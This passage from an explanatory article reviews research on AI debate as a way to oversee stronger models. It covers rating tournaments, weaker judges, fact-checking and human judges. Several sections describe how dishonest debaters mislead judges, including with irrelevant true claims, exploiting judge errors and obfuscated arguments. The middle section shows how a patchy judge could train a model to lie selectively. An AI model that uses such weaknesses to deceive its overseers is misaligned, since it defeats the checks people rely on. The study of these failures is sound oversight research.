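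Every debater had a higher correct rating than incorrect rating. On questions with a source text that the judge could not see, the advantage seemed to grow slightly with debater strength, and judge accuracy in self-play rose too. On questions without a source text, such as mathematics, logic and exam questions, the advantage was especially large but showed no clear trend with strength. The debaters' aggregate ratings were also closer together on these questions, and judge accuracy varied less from debater to debater. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the trend Khan and colleagues found may not extend reliably beyond stories.

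They suggest that the judge depends less on the debaters when it can work on the question independently. This could explain both the large advantage and the missing trend. Suppose that, on questions the judge cannot answer alone, the honest side wins 55% of debates between two copies of a weak debater and 75% between two copies of a strong one. Suppose also that the judge decides 80% of questions from its own knowledge and gets 90% of those right, whatever the debaters write.

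| | Weak debater | Strong debater | Difference in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest win rate when the judge relies on the debate | 55% | 75% | |
| Advantage in points | 35 | 191 | 156 |
| Honest win rate when the judge decides 80% of questions itself | 83% | 87% | |
| Advantage in points | 275 | 330 | 55 |

The judge's knowledge raises both debaters' advantage and shrinks the measured difference between them by about two thirds. In the extreme case, a judge that ignored the debate would give every debater the same advantage, however weak.

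This cannot be the whole explanation, because debates did change the judge's answers. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiments, on questions without a source text, Gemini Pro 1.5 was less accurate as a judge after reading debates than when it answered alone. Those debates had three rounds and both debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, so they differ from those in the rating study. But they show that the true side can have a large advantage even when debate helps the false side.

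The missing trend could also be due to chance. If the 512 pairings came from the eight sets of questions without images, 192 of them had a source text and 320 did not. Dividing these among ten pairs of debaters and two assignments leaves only about 10 debates per win rate with a source text and 16 without. The margin of error for a single debater's advantage would then be well over 100 points, enough to hide a trend as steep as the one in the example above.

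Selecting among drafts had less effect in Kenton and colleagues' experiments than in Khan and colleagues'. Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to raise Gemini Pro 1.5's rating, but judge accuracy did not improve significantly in a separate comparison. Kenton and colleagues consider this mildly bad news for debate as a training method, because researchers use draft selection to approximate training with less compute.

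### Debaters trained to win

Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate. They first taught it using transcripts from people and GPT-4 models, then had it debate copies of itself. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the researchers continued the debate from each to see how confident the judge became in that side's answer. They used the judge's confidence to train the model to prefer the more successful speech. The training rewarded winning and never used the answer key.

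One study tested versions of a debater model saved during training, using two-turn debates on 433 questions about stories. The version trained only on transcripts won 31% of its matches against an average version, while the fully trained version won 67%. When each version debated itself, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained version than with the transcript-only one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

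Training increased the honest advantage much less than it increased the model's strength. Across all versions, the judge was right in about 77% of debates. If training raised accuracy from 75% to 79%, illustrative figures near that average, the honest advantage grew by 39 points, from 191 to 230. The same training made the model strong enough to win 82.5% of its matches against the version trained only on transcripts, a lead of 269 points. If that lead reflects the average improvement on the two sides, the model's rating rose by roughly 290 points when arguing the correct side and roughly 250 when arguing the incorrect side.

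These figures are approximate, and 269 points probably overstates the gain. Arnesen and colleagues awarded each match to the debater with the higher average confidence from the judge over both assignments. This cancels out differences in how easy the answers are to defend and can make win rates more one-sided than in single debates. Even so, the training must have made the model much better at defending false answers and improved its defense of true ones somewhat more.

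The growing advantage seems to come mainly from presenting better evidence, and there is little sign that the honest debater became better at refuting lies. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words than the version trained only on transcripts. Judges did just as well after one turn as after two, even though debaters could respond to each other only in the second turn.

According to Arnesen and colleagues, earlier work in Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 update on debate research at Anthropic, which used reinforcement learning to train debaters on the same kind of questions, did not find a significant gain in judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call the same work promising and say it found a stronger link between debater skill and judge accuracy than they did. They may be describing different parts of the work, because it also tested debaters without additional training. Evidence that training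 itself increases the honest advantage therefore rests mainly on one small model and a gain of 4 percentage points.

### What a rising line means

The trend plot compares two quantities that come from the same pair of ratings. The honest advantage is the correct rating minus the incorrect rating, and the aggregate rating is roughly the average of the two. Working out how these quantities vary together gives

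covariance of advantage and aggregate = ½ × (variance of correct ratings − variance of incorrect ratings)

The variance measures how widely ratings are spread across debaters. The slope of a straight line fitted to the plot has the same sign as the covariance of the two plotted quantities. The line therefore rises if debaters' ratings for arguing the correct side vary more than their ratings for arguing the incorrect side, is flat if the two vary equally, and falls if the incorrect-side ratings vary more.

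In the earlier example of debaters P, Q and R, correct ratings ranged from 60 to 250 and incorrect ratings only from 0 to 50, so the advantage rose steeply with strength. But P, the strongest debater, was also the best at defending false answers. The advantage can grow even as debaters get better at defending false answers, provided that they improve more at defending true ones.

That can still be good for training. If a debater's correct rating rises more than its incorrect rating, the honest side wins more often when the debater faces a copy of itself. But the plot does not show why incorrect ratings vary less, and some possible explanations would not apply to other tasks or future models.

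One explanation is that a story contains limited evidence, and even a highly skilled dishonest debater cannot produce a verified quotation that does not exist. A strong debater may therefore find most of the useful passages for the false answer and then have little room to improve, while it continues to find useful evidence for the true one. Incorrect ratings might vary just as much as correct ones on questions where a debater could support a false answer with a long, plausible chain of reasoning.

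Honesty training could have a similar effect. A model that concedes or argues half-heartedly for false answers will have a low incorrect rating however capable it is. If the stronger models in a tournament have also had more honesty training, their advantage will be larger for a reason that would not apply to a model trying to deceive the judge. Selecting among drafts should reduce this problem because a draft that concedes is unlikely to be the most persuasive one. Critiques made the problem worse in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

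Random error can also bias the line's slope, because the same debates determine both axes. If correct ratings are noisier than incorrect ones, their extra variance creates an upward slope even when there is no trend. Khan and colleagues' self-play results largely avoid this problem because their accuracy figures came from different questions than the ratings did.

### The weakest debaters and the number of models

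When the judge cannot answer the questions alone, true positions have an advantage of about zero if the debaters write nonsense, because the judge has no basis for preferring either answer. If true positions have any advantage when the debaters are competent, the plot must rise somewhere between these two levels of strength. A rise from the bottom of the scale therefore adds little to the finding that the advantage exists with competent debaters, and it doesn't show how the advantage changes as they become stronger.

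A straight-line fit can hide a decline in the honest advantage among the strongest debaters. Suppose four debaters have aggregate ratings of −270, −100, 0 and 140, and honest advantages of 20, 120, 200 and 170 points. The fitted line rises by 40 points for every 100 rating points and predicts an advantage of about 287 for a debater rated 340, even though the advantage fell from 200 to 170 between the two strongest debaters.

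Khan and colleagues' debaters vary widely in strength mainly because they include GPT-3.5-Turbo, so that model could account for much of the trend. In another comparison, limited to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 with different numbers of drafts, judge accuracy still rose with the debaters' win rates. This is the best evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo alone did not produce the trend. But Arnesen and colleagues consider the relationship ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that it weakens among stronger debaters.

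The results with human judges fit this more cautious view. Khan and colleagues ran eight experiments with GPT-4 debaters, ranging from GPT-4 with one draft to GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 drafts. Across these experiments, people who read the debates without taking part chose the right answer 86% to 92% of the time. Accuracy was significantly lower with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as debaters, so using weaker models made a difference. However, each experiment used different questions, and an increase of a few points among the GPT-4 debaters could have gone unnoticed.

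Arnesen and colleagues' experiment is less vulnerable to this objection. Even the weakest version of their debater had learned from debate transcripts, and accuracy was already well above chance on average. Accuracy rose because a model that could already debate got better at it. But the model had only 8 billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about the strongest debaters.

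The plot also has fewer independent observations than points. Seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo have the same knowledge, training and weaknesses, so if something unrelated to strength gives one version a large advantage, the others will probably have it too. Khan and colleagues' 20 debaters come from four base models, as do Kenton and colleagues' five. If advantage had nothing to do with strength, the advantages of four models would still increase in order of strength one time in 24 by chance.

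Resampling questions, as both groups did to calculate uncertainty, doesn't solve this problem, because it shows how the results might change with other stories or exam questions but not with other language models. Researchers can partly correct for the problem by fitting a separate line within each model family. If the advantage rises with debater strength within GPT-4-Turbo and also within Claude 2.1, differences between the companies' training methods cannot explain the rise. Such differences also cannot explain any trend in Arnesen and colleagues' comparison, because all the versions came from the same model, but that comparison still covers only one model.

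### Measurements with newer models

The studies from 2025 and 2026 used much stronger models, but most were designed to answer other questions. The closest in design is the 2025 tournament by Carro and colleagues, in which the gap between a model's ratings when arguing for and against its own view did not simply follow the model's strength. This result gives reason not to assume that a trend among older models will continue, but it doesn't measure the advantage of truth.

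In 2026, Carro and colleagues used only one debater model, and Elasky and colleagues did not assign fixed sides. Sudhir and colleagues used models from 2024. None of these studies repeats the rating test with current models, and the direct evidence that the advantage grows with debater strength still comes from models from 2023 and 2024.

A useful replication would include more base models and leave out any that cannot argue coherently. It would plot the correct and incorrect ratings separately as well as their difference, count the concessions on each side, and report the slope among the strongest debaters. With ten base models spread evenly over 200 rating points, 1,600 self-play debates per model would measure each model's advantage to within about 20 points. If the models differed only in strength, those 16,000 debates could detect a rise of a little over 10 points in advantage for every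 100 points of strength. Arnesen and colleagues' figures correspond to roughly 15 points per 100, which would be detectable, though only just if the models also differed in other ways.

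## Testing whether the advantage survives a weaker judge

Stronger debaters make a judge more accurate only if the judge can tell which side has the better case. People who use debate to supervise future models will know less than the debaters and may also reason less well, so the advantage true positions have with a capable judge could disappear with a weaker one. Researchers test this by keeping the debaters the same and varying the judge. What they learn depends on the kind of disadvantage they give the judge.

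### Information, reasoning and tools

Debaters can be ahead of a judge in three ways:

- They may have information that the judge lacks, such as the text of a story.
- They may reason better than the judge about a problem that everyone can see.
- They may have tools that the judge cannot use, such as a calculator or a way to run code.

An honest debater can often close an information gap with one good quotation, because the judge only has to understand the passage. A reasoning gap is harder to close, because the judge may not see why a step in the opponent's proof is faulty even after the honest debater finds it and explains it correctly. When Kenton and colleagues read the logic debates that their strongest judge got wrong, they found that the honest debater had often identified the actual flaw but the judge had made no use of it.

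With a tool gap, the judge may understand a result but be unable to confirm that the debater obtained it. The quotation checker in the story experiments solves a similar problem by letting the judge trust a quoted passage without having the story. Researchers have studied tool gaps the least. Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to some of their debaters but not to the judge, and Kenton and colleagues list tool use and code execution among the differences they would like to test.

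Each gap also needs its own baseline. For an information gap, researchers can compare the debate judge with the same judge given no text and given the full text. A reasoning gap has no missing text to supply, so they can compare the debate judge with its own best attempt at the problem, which may include worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

Khan and colleagues chose stories after getting poor results from debates without an information gap. When GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten sets of questions, it answered less accurately after a debate than with the best method of answering directly, except on TruthfulQA. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did no better on the exam questions in MMLU after reading debates between GPT-4 models than when it answered alone. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. On the much harder science questions in GPQA,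 the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case. Khan and colleagues recommended trying the weaker-judge setup again with the next generation of models.

### Changing the judge while the debates stay the same

If a new judge also means new debates, a change in the honest win rate could come from either. Researchers can avoid this by storing the transcripts:

1. Run the debates without any participation by the judge.
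2. Show every judge the same transcripts, with the answers in both orders.
3. Ask every judge the same questions without a transcript.
4. Calculate each judge's honest win rate and subtract its unaided baseline on the rating scale.
5. Compare the judges question by question.

The last step makes the comparison more precise. Suppose one judge is right in 76% of 400 debates and another in 70%. If they judged separate sets of debates, the 6-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points. If they judged the same debates, they might disagree on only 60 questions, with the better judge right on 42 and the other on 18. The difference would still be 6 points, but its margin of error would be less than 4 because the questions on which the judges agree would no longer add noise.

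Stored transcripts cannot show how debaters would adapt to a new judge. A model that trains against a weak judge will look for arguments that mislead that judge, and debates written for another judge may contain few such arguments. A weak judge that does well on stored transcripts could therefore do worse once debaters start training against it. Reusing transcripts also rules out questions from the judge, since different judges would ask different ones. This seems a small loss, because in Khan and colleagues' experiments people were equally accurate with and without the chance to ask questions, and model judges did worse when a model had questioned the debaters.

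Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same debates as GPT-4-Turbo, which was the most accurate of the three at every level of debater strength. In a comparison on 400 questions with their strongest debaters, stronger judges were also more accurate after a debate and closed more of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the whole story. But in consultancy, stronger judges were hardly more accurate than weak ones. Judges seem to benefit more from an opponent's criticism when they are better able to follow it.

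Longer debates widened the gap in accuracy between judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate for up to six rounds. A weak judge can apparently lose track of a debate that a stronger one still follows. With a weak judge, adding rounds to give the honest side more time may therefore help the dishonest side.

The debaters' ratings are also further apart under the stronger judges. A simple model shows why. Suppose a capable judge picks the honest side in 60% of debates between copies of a weak debater and 80% of debates between copies of a strong one. A second judge reaches the same verdicts, except in the 40% of debates where it loses track of the arguments and guesses.

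| | Weak debater | Strong debater | Difference in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest win rate, capable judge | 60% | 80% | |
| Advantage in points | 70 | 241 | 171 |
| Honest win rate, judge that guesses in 40% of debates | 56% | 68% | |
| Advantage in points | 42 | 131 | 89 |

When the judge guesses, both debaters' honest advantage shrinks and appears to grow more slowly as debaters get stronger. A flat trend with a weak judge may therefore mean only that the judge could not tell the debaters apart.

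Researchers can also vary the strength of a single judge. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo for three verdicts on each debate and took the majority, which raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. Showing it four example debates with the right answers raised accuracy by 6 points. The examples made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse, but fine-tuning it on 569 samples from debates between people improved it enough to match Claude 2.1. Fine-tuning it to imitate human judges' written reasoning made it worse. Kenton and colleagues, using other judges and tasks, found that examples gave no significant benefit and that asking judges to reason before answering either made no difference or lowered accuracy. They suspect that weak judges that write out their own reasoning pay less attention to the better reasoning in the debate.

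### Four judges and two kinds of question

Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 for both debaters and compared four judges, from the small open model Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The debates had three rounds, and each debater submitted the best of four drafts. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without the source text.

| Judge | Questions with a source text hidden from the judge | Text questions without a hidden source |
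|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better with debate | worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | better with debate | better with debate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better with debate | no significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better with debate | worse with debate |

When judges couldn't read the source text, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Gemma 7B was more accurate when it had the whole text, so it could have used the passages the debaters quoted, but Kenton and colleagues measured no gain from having two stronger models debate. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate.

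On the questions without a hidden text, debate failed with both the weakest and the strongest judges. The strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, knew as much as the debaters, so they could teach it little but could still mislead it. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were weaker than the debaters but capable enough to follow them, and Kenton and colleagues consider these two the best guide to supervising a stronger model. Only GPT-3.5 improved, and the evidence is thin. Its p-value was 0.037, and if debate made no difference to any of the four judges, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about one time in seven.

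Kenton and colleagues suggest that training may have put debate at a disadvantage. Developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, and they choose between training methods using tests of direct question answering. Judging a debate is less familiar to the models, and some practice might raise a judge's accuracy without making it any better at the underlying problems. If so, weak judges could do better than the table shows.

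### Rating the judge as a player

In the tournaments described so far, only the debaters have ratings, and changing the judge requires a new set of them. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) instead treats supervision as a game between an overseer and a deceiver, and rates both. In debate, the overseer is the judge, who wins by picking the true answer. The deceiver wins if the judge picks the false one. The Elo formula uses the two ratings to predict how often the judge wins.

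These ratings measure skill only at this game. Engels and colleagues then ask how that skill depends on a model's general capability, which is rated separately. A model with a general rating 400 points higher may be much less than 400 points better at judging debates or deceiving a judge.

The same gap in general capability can leave a judge fairly reliable or worse than chance, depending on how much general capability adds to skill at deceiving. Suppose a judge leads an equally capable deceiver by 150 points in the debate game and wins 70% of the time. The deceiver then improves by 400 points in general capability. If every 100 points of general capability add 20 points of skill at deceiving, the deceiver's game rating rises by 80, and the judge still wins 60% of the time. If every 100 points add 60, the rating rises by 240, and the judge wins only 37% of the time.

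A constant gap in general capability between judge and deceiver doesn't guarantee constant reliability either. Suppose every 100 points of general capability adds 20 points of skill at the game for the judge and 60 for the deceiver. If both gain general capability at the same pace, the judge falls further behind in the game.

Engels and colleagues also study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, debate had the highest success rate at a fixed rating gap among the four games tested. Success fell in every game as the supervised system became stronger. These results favour debate over the other three games but do not show that it will keep working as systems improve.

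A debater's correct and incorrect ratings come from contests between debaters in front of the same judge, whereas an overseer's rating measures the judge's own success against deception. In a debate, the judge's rating can also rise because the honest debater argues better. The two kinds of rating are on separate scales, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

Researchers who want to study judges and debaters together could extend the tournament formula. For honest debater P, dishonest debater Q and a given judge,

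honest side's lead = s × (P's correct rating − Q's incorrect rating) + b

The judge's sensitivity to the difference between the debaters is s, and b is how far its own knowledge tilts it towards the true answer. A reference judge with s = 1 and b = 0 sets the rating scale. If P leads Q by 230 points with that judge, P wins 79% of debates when arguing for true answers. With a judge that has s = 0.5 and knows nothing about the questions (b = 0), the lead shrinks to 115 points and the win rate to 66%. A higher s would produce a wider range of ratings, which Khan and colleagues obtained with stronger judges.

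### Letting the judge check some of the claims

In a small experiment in 2026, giving a weak judge a limited ability to check facts hurt the honest side, even though checking ought to help it.

The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Answering a question required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, had access to the description and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. One judge was a third copy of the same model, and the other was the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Neither judge could read the description, but each could ask a checker, another copy of the larger model, whether the text supported particular claims. The checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experimenter varied the number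 of checks but used the same transcripts each time.

| Checks allowed | Dishonest win rate, 70B judge | Honest advantage in points | Dishonest win rate, 8B judge | Honest advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 685 | 18.6% | 256 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 406 | 21.4% | 226 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 394 | 26.1% | 181 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 501 | 23.0% | 210 |
| 20 | 0.0% | – | not tested | – |

The row without checks isolates the effect of reasoning ability, because both judges read the same debates and lacked the same information. The dishonest debater won about ten times as often with the small judge, but the honest debater still had an advantage of more than 250 points.

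With one check, the larger judge got about 28 debates wrong, up from about 6, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The small judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% could easily be chance, and only the result with two checks suggests a real decline. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from just 39 debates, so the true dishonest win rate could still be 5%.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes of these new mistakes. Sometimes the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the checker wrongly rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, so the checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". Other times, the judge asked about a true but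 irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better case. Checker errors caused about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, and true but irrelevant claims caused about 80% of the small judge's.

A better checker would remove many of the larger judge's new mistakes. Even a perfectly reliable one would not help the small judge, which cannot tell which claim decides the question. Dishonest debaters could exploit this by filling their arguments with true but irrelevant statements. In this experiment they were not trained against the judge and may have done so only by accident.

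The high honest win rates also lack a baseline. The judges could not have known anything about invented worlds, but the wording of the answers may have revealed which one was right. In the one published example, only the right answer includes a specific figure. Testing the judges on the questions and answers alone would show how much of the 685 points came from the debates.

### Weak judges of code and logic

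Elasky and colleagues tested the reasoning gap with newer models, using their protocol with a critic that may agree or disagree. The proposer and critic are copies of the stronger model, and the judge sees the problem, the solution and both sets of arguments. The researchers used 976 programming problems, whose solutions they could check by running the code, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids.

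The table shows how often each model solved the problems by itself and how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 over open consultancy. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
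| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gap in problem-solving ability between judge and critic does not explain which judges benefited from the critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and still gained 14 points from a much stronger critic. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap, about 9 percentage points, but only the Qwen judge benefited.

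Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that the three successful pairs met and the other two did not. First, the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better. Second, the judge has to test the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking much less often after seeing a critique.

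Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give an example of each outcome. In one programming task, the program has to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total for a tree with n nodes is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case, a tree with three nodes and a required total of 3, which is below the minimum of 5. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the case and rejected the program.

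In the other example, a program failed when its input was zero, and the honest critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table of checks that included the zero case, but the table relied on a special rule that did not exist in the code. The judge rejected the correct objection with high confidence. Debate is supposed to help a weak judge by reducing the problem to a single small check. The critic had done this, but the judge got that check wrong.

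On the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's. The judges therefore gained nearly all the benefit the critic could provide, but a developer could have obtained about the same labels by asking the critic directly. Developers need a judge because the critic might be untrustworthy, and these critics argued for the verdict they believed. The experiment therefore does not test whether the judges' checking would protect them from a critic trying to mislead them.

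Five pairs also cannot show which of the two conditions matters more, because both conditions failed in the same pairs. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so a general ability threshold for judges would also fit the results. The size of the gain depends on the judge's prompt too. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mainly because it improved the judge's performance without a critic.

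Later rounds did not affect the results. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message agreed with the full-debate verdicts 94% to 99% of the time on the successful pairs. Elasky and colleagues recommend two steps before relying on debate for a new kind of task: measuring the critic and the judge on a small set of problems with known answers, then reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the objections.

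### People as judges

The first studies of debate on hard reading questions used people in every role. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and a two-turn follow-up. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues count these results among the evidence that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage.

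Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and made the debates longer and more interactive. The judge could comment after each round and chose when to stop, with a small score penalty for every extra round. Many debaters had competitive experience, and judges learned the right answer after each debate so they could improve. Each of these changes may have contributed to the judges' 84% accuracy, but the study was not designed to separate their effects.

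In 46% of the remaining mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's latest reasoning. Better debaters could catch what was missed, and a minimum number of rounds would prevent some of the early stops.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges became less accurate in debates and more accurate in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet as good as people at deception or argument, which would explain why having an opponent made no difference. It is therefore risky to evaluate a protocol by how well people cope with today's deceivers, because judges may become less reliable once models learn to deceive better.

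Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit with model debaters a few months later. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, selected for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well, without using the answer key. On 47 questions, these judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. They were more accurate than the model judges of the time and tended to be underconfident, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. About two thirds of the human verdicts were given with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Combining six people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as much as 98%.

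In a survey of 16 judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Their high accuracy is therefore mainly evidence of how well people weigh verified passages, and it may not carry over to debates where judges must follow a difficult proof.

In the test with lower-rated debaters, human judges were about equally accurate whether the debater was Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though model judges had rated the two far apart. If different things persuade people and models, judges do not fall on a single scale from weak to strong, and an advantage that holds when a small model replaces a large one as judge may not hold when a person does.

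Judges also differ in what they believe before the debate starts. Michael and colleagues used debates about fictional stories, so judges usually began with almost no opinion. In 91% of debates, the probability they stated beforehand was between 45% and 55%. Outside such experiments, a judge may already favour the false answer, as about half of the people did in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues.

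If a debate contains enough evidence to quadruple the odds of the true answer, that answer gains 241 rating points.

| Judge's belief in the true answer before the debate | Belief after the debate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% |

The debate is equally informative in every row, but the judge who started with a false belief ends up undecided. People in Carro and colleagues' study did move towards the truth on average, so debate can still help judges who start with a false belief, but the honest side needs a stronger case than experiments with undecided judges suggest. Researchers could test whether the honest side can make that case by recording the judge's belief before each debate and reporting the honest win rate separately for judges who began on the wrong side.

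## Deciding what a measured advantage is evidence for

A high honest win rate can show that a judge's verdicts are mostly right without showing that a model trained on those verdicts would become honest. Developers could use debate to label answers as right or wrong or to reward a model during training, and the two uses need different evidence. Sudhir and colleagues make a similar distinction between catching a model's false statements while it is in use and training it so that honesty is its best policy.

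### Labelling answers and training a model

For labelling, the size of the honest win rate matters. If the honest side wins 90% of debates, about one label in ten is wrong. The developer can decide whether that is good enough, and can send doubtful cases to an expert.

For training, which answer wins more often on each question matters more than the size of its lead. A model rewarded for winning will learn to give the true answer wherever that answer wins more than half the time, whether it wins 60% of debates or 95%. A small lead mainly makes learning slower. On a single question, it takes about 90 debates to be reasonably sure which answer wins more often if the true one wins 60% of the time, and about 9,600 if it wins 51%.

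An average honest win rate does not show whether the true answer wins more often than the false one on every question. Suppose two judges each side with the honest debater in 90% of debates. The steady judge does so 90% of the time on every question. The patchy judge does so 98% of the time on nine questions in ten, but only 18% of the time on the tenth. A developer then trains a model that chooses which answer to defend, while an equally skilled opponent defends the other.

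| | Steady judge | Patchy judge |
|---|---|---|
| Honest win rate on nine questions in ten | 90% | 98% |
| Honest win rate on the tenth question | 90% | 18% |
| Average honest win rate | 90% | 90% |
| Model's win rate if it always tells the truth | 90% | 90% |
| Model's win rate if it always picks the answer that wins more often | 90% | 96.4% |
| Share of true answers after training | 100% | 90% |

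With the steady judge, the model ends up fully honest even though one verdict in ten is wrong. With the patchy judge, it learns to lie on a tenth of the questions, and its win rate rises from 90% to 96.4%. A developer without an answer key would see only the rising win rate and might mistake it for progress.

The model has to recognise the questions on which lying wins, but it doesn't need to be certain. If it thinks a question has probability p of belonging to the bad tenth, it should expect the true answer to win with probability 98% − 80% × p, which falls below 50% once p exceeds 60%. A weak model that couldn't tell the questions apart would do best by always telling the truth, so the same judge could make that model honest and a stronger one selectively dishonest.

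Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, raise the same concern about using models as checkers. They point out that good average performance can hide systematic failures, such as a preference for longer answers, which a model could exploit. They propose instead limiting the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever the model does. For example, a conference organiser could check a schedule against one of its J requirements, chosen at random. If the schedule breaks any requirement, this check has at least a 1/J probability of detecting it, however persuasive the model is. Few debates offer such a guarantee, because it depends on knowing in advance what a flaw would look like and how likely a check is to find it.

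### Finding the questions on which the false answer wins

Breaking the results down by type of question is the simplest way to look for a patchy judge. Suppose a test has 40 questions on each of ten topics. If all the bad questions belong to one topic, the honest side wins about 7 of the 40 debates on that topic and about 39 of 40 on each of the others, which would be hard to miss. But if the bad questions are spread evenly, the honest side wins about 90% of the debates on every topic. Researchers should therefore also group questions by features that a debater could exploit, such as how many steps of reasoning a question needs or whether one quotation can settle it.

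Repeating the debates can expose bad questions without sorting the questions into categories. If the debaters write ten new debates on each of the 400 questions, the patchy judge should side with the dishonest debater in most of the ten on about 39 of the 40 bad questions. The steady judge would do so by chance on only about one question in 7,000. Real questions won't divide so neatly into two groups, but the share of questions on which the honest side usually loses is more informative about training than the share of debates it loses.

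Using several judges is another check. In 2026, Carro and colleagues introduced debate tests with more than one judge, citing research in which groups judged more accurately than individuals. If three judges like the steady one make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time. Three judges like the patchy one are right only 90.7% of the time, because voting makes them wrong more often on the questions they judge badly. When a majority vote barely improves accuracy, the judges are probably making the same mistakes.

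These methods can show where the failures occur, but researchers have to read the debates to find out why. Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 24 misjudged debates, 12 on logic puzzles and 12 on TruthfulQA, and the table lists all the causes they identified.

| Main cause of the wrong verdict | Logic puzzles | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| The judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| The question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater used this | 0 | 6 |
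| The honest debater argued poorly | 1 | 2 |
| The dishonest debater drew an inattentive judge to part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| The judge needed outside information to decide | 0 | 1 |

These causes have different consequences for training. Honest debaters that argue poorly could improve with practice. The judge's logical errors are more worrying, because a debater could learn which kinds of steps the judge gets wrong and build false arguments around them. Ambiguous questions are partly a defect of the test, and removing them would raise the honest win rate. But real users' questions are often ambiguous too, so a developer who removes them all would no longer measure a weakness that debaters could exploit.

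Twelve debates per task are too few to estimate precisely how common each type of error is. Even finding logical errors in 11 of 12 debates is compatible with a true share as low as 62%. Reading only debates that the honest side lost also cannot show whether an error caused the loss, because the same error may be just as common in debates that the honest side won. Researchers could check this by including some of the won debates and hiding the verdicts from the readers.

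### Obfuscated arguments

Another kind of failure might appear only once debaters are strong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions that are simple to state but have counterintuitive answers. In these debates, a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

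For example, Alice might have to argue that 8,051 is prime, even though it equals 83 × 97. A number of this size that is not prime must have a divisor between 2 and 89.

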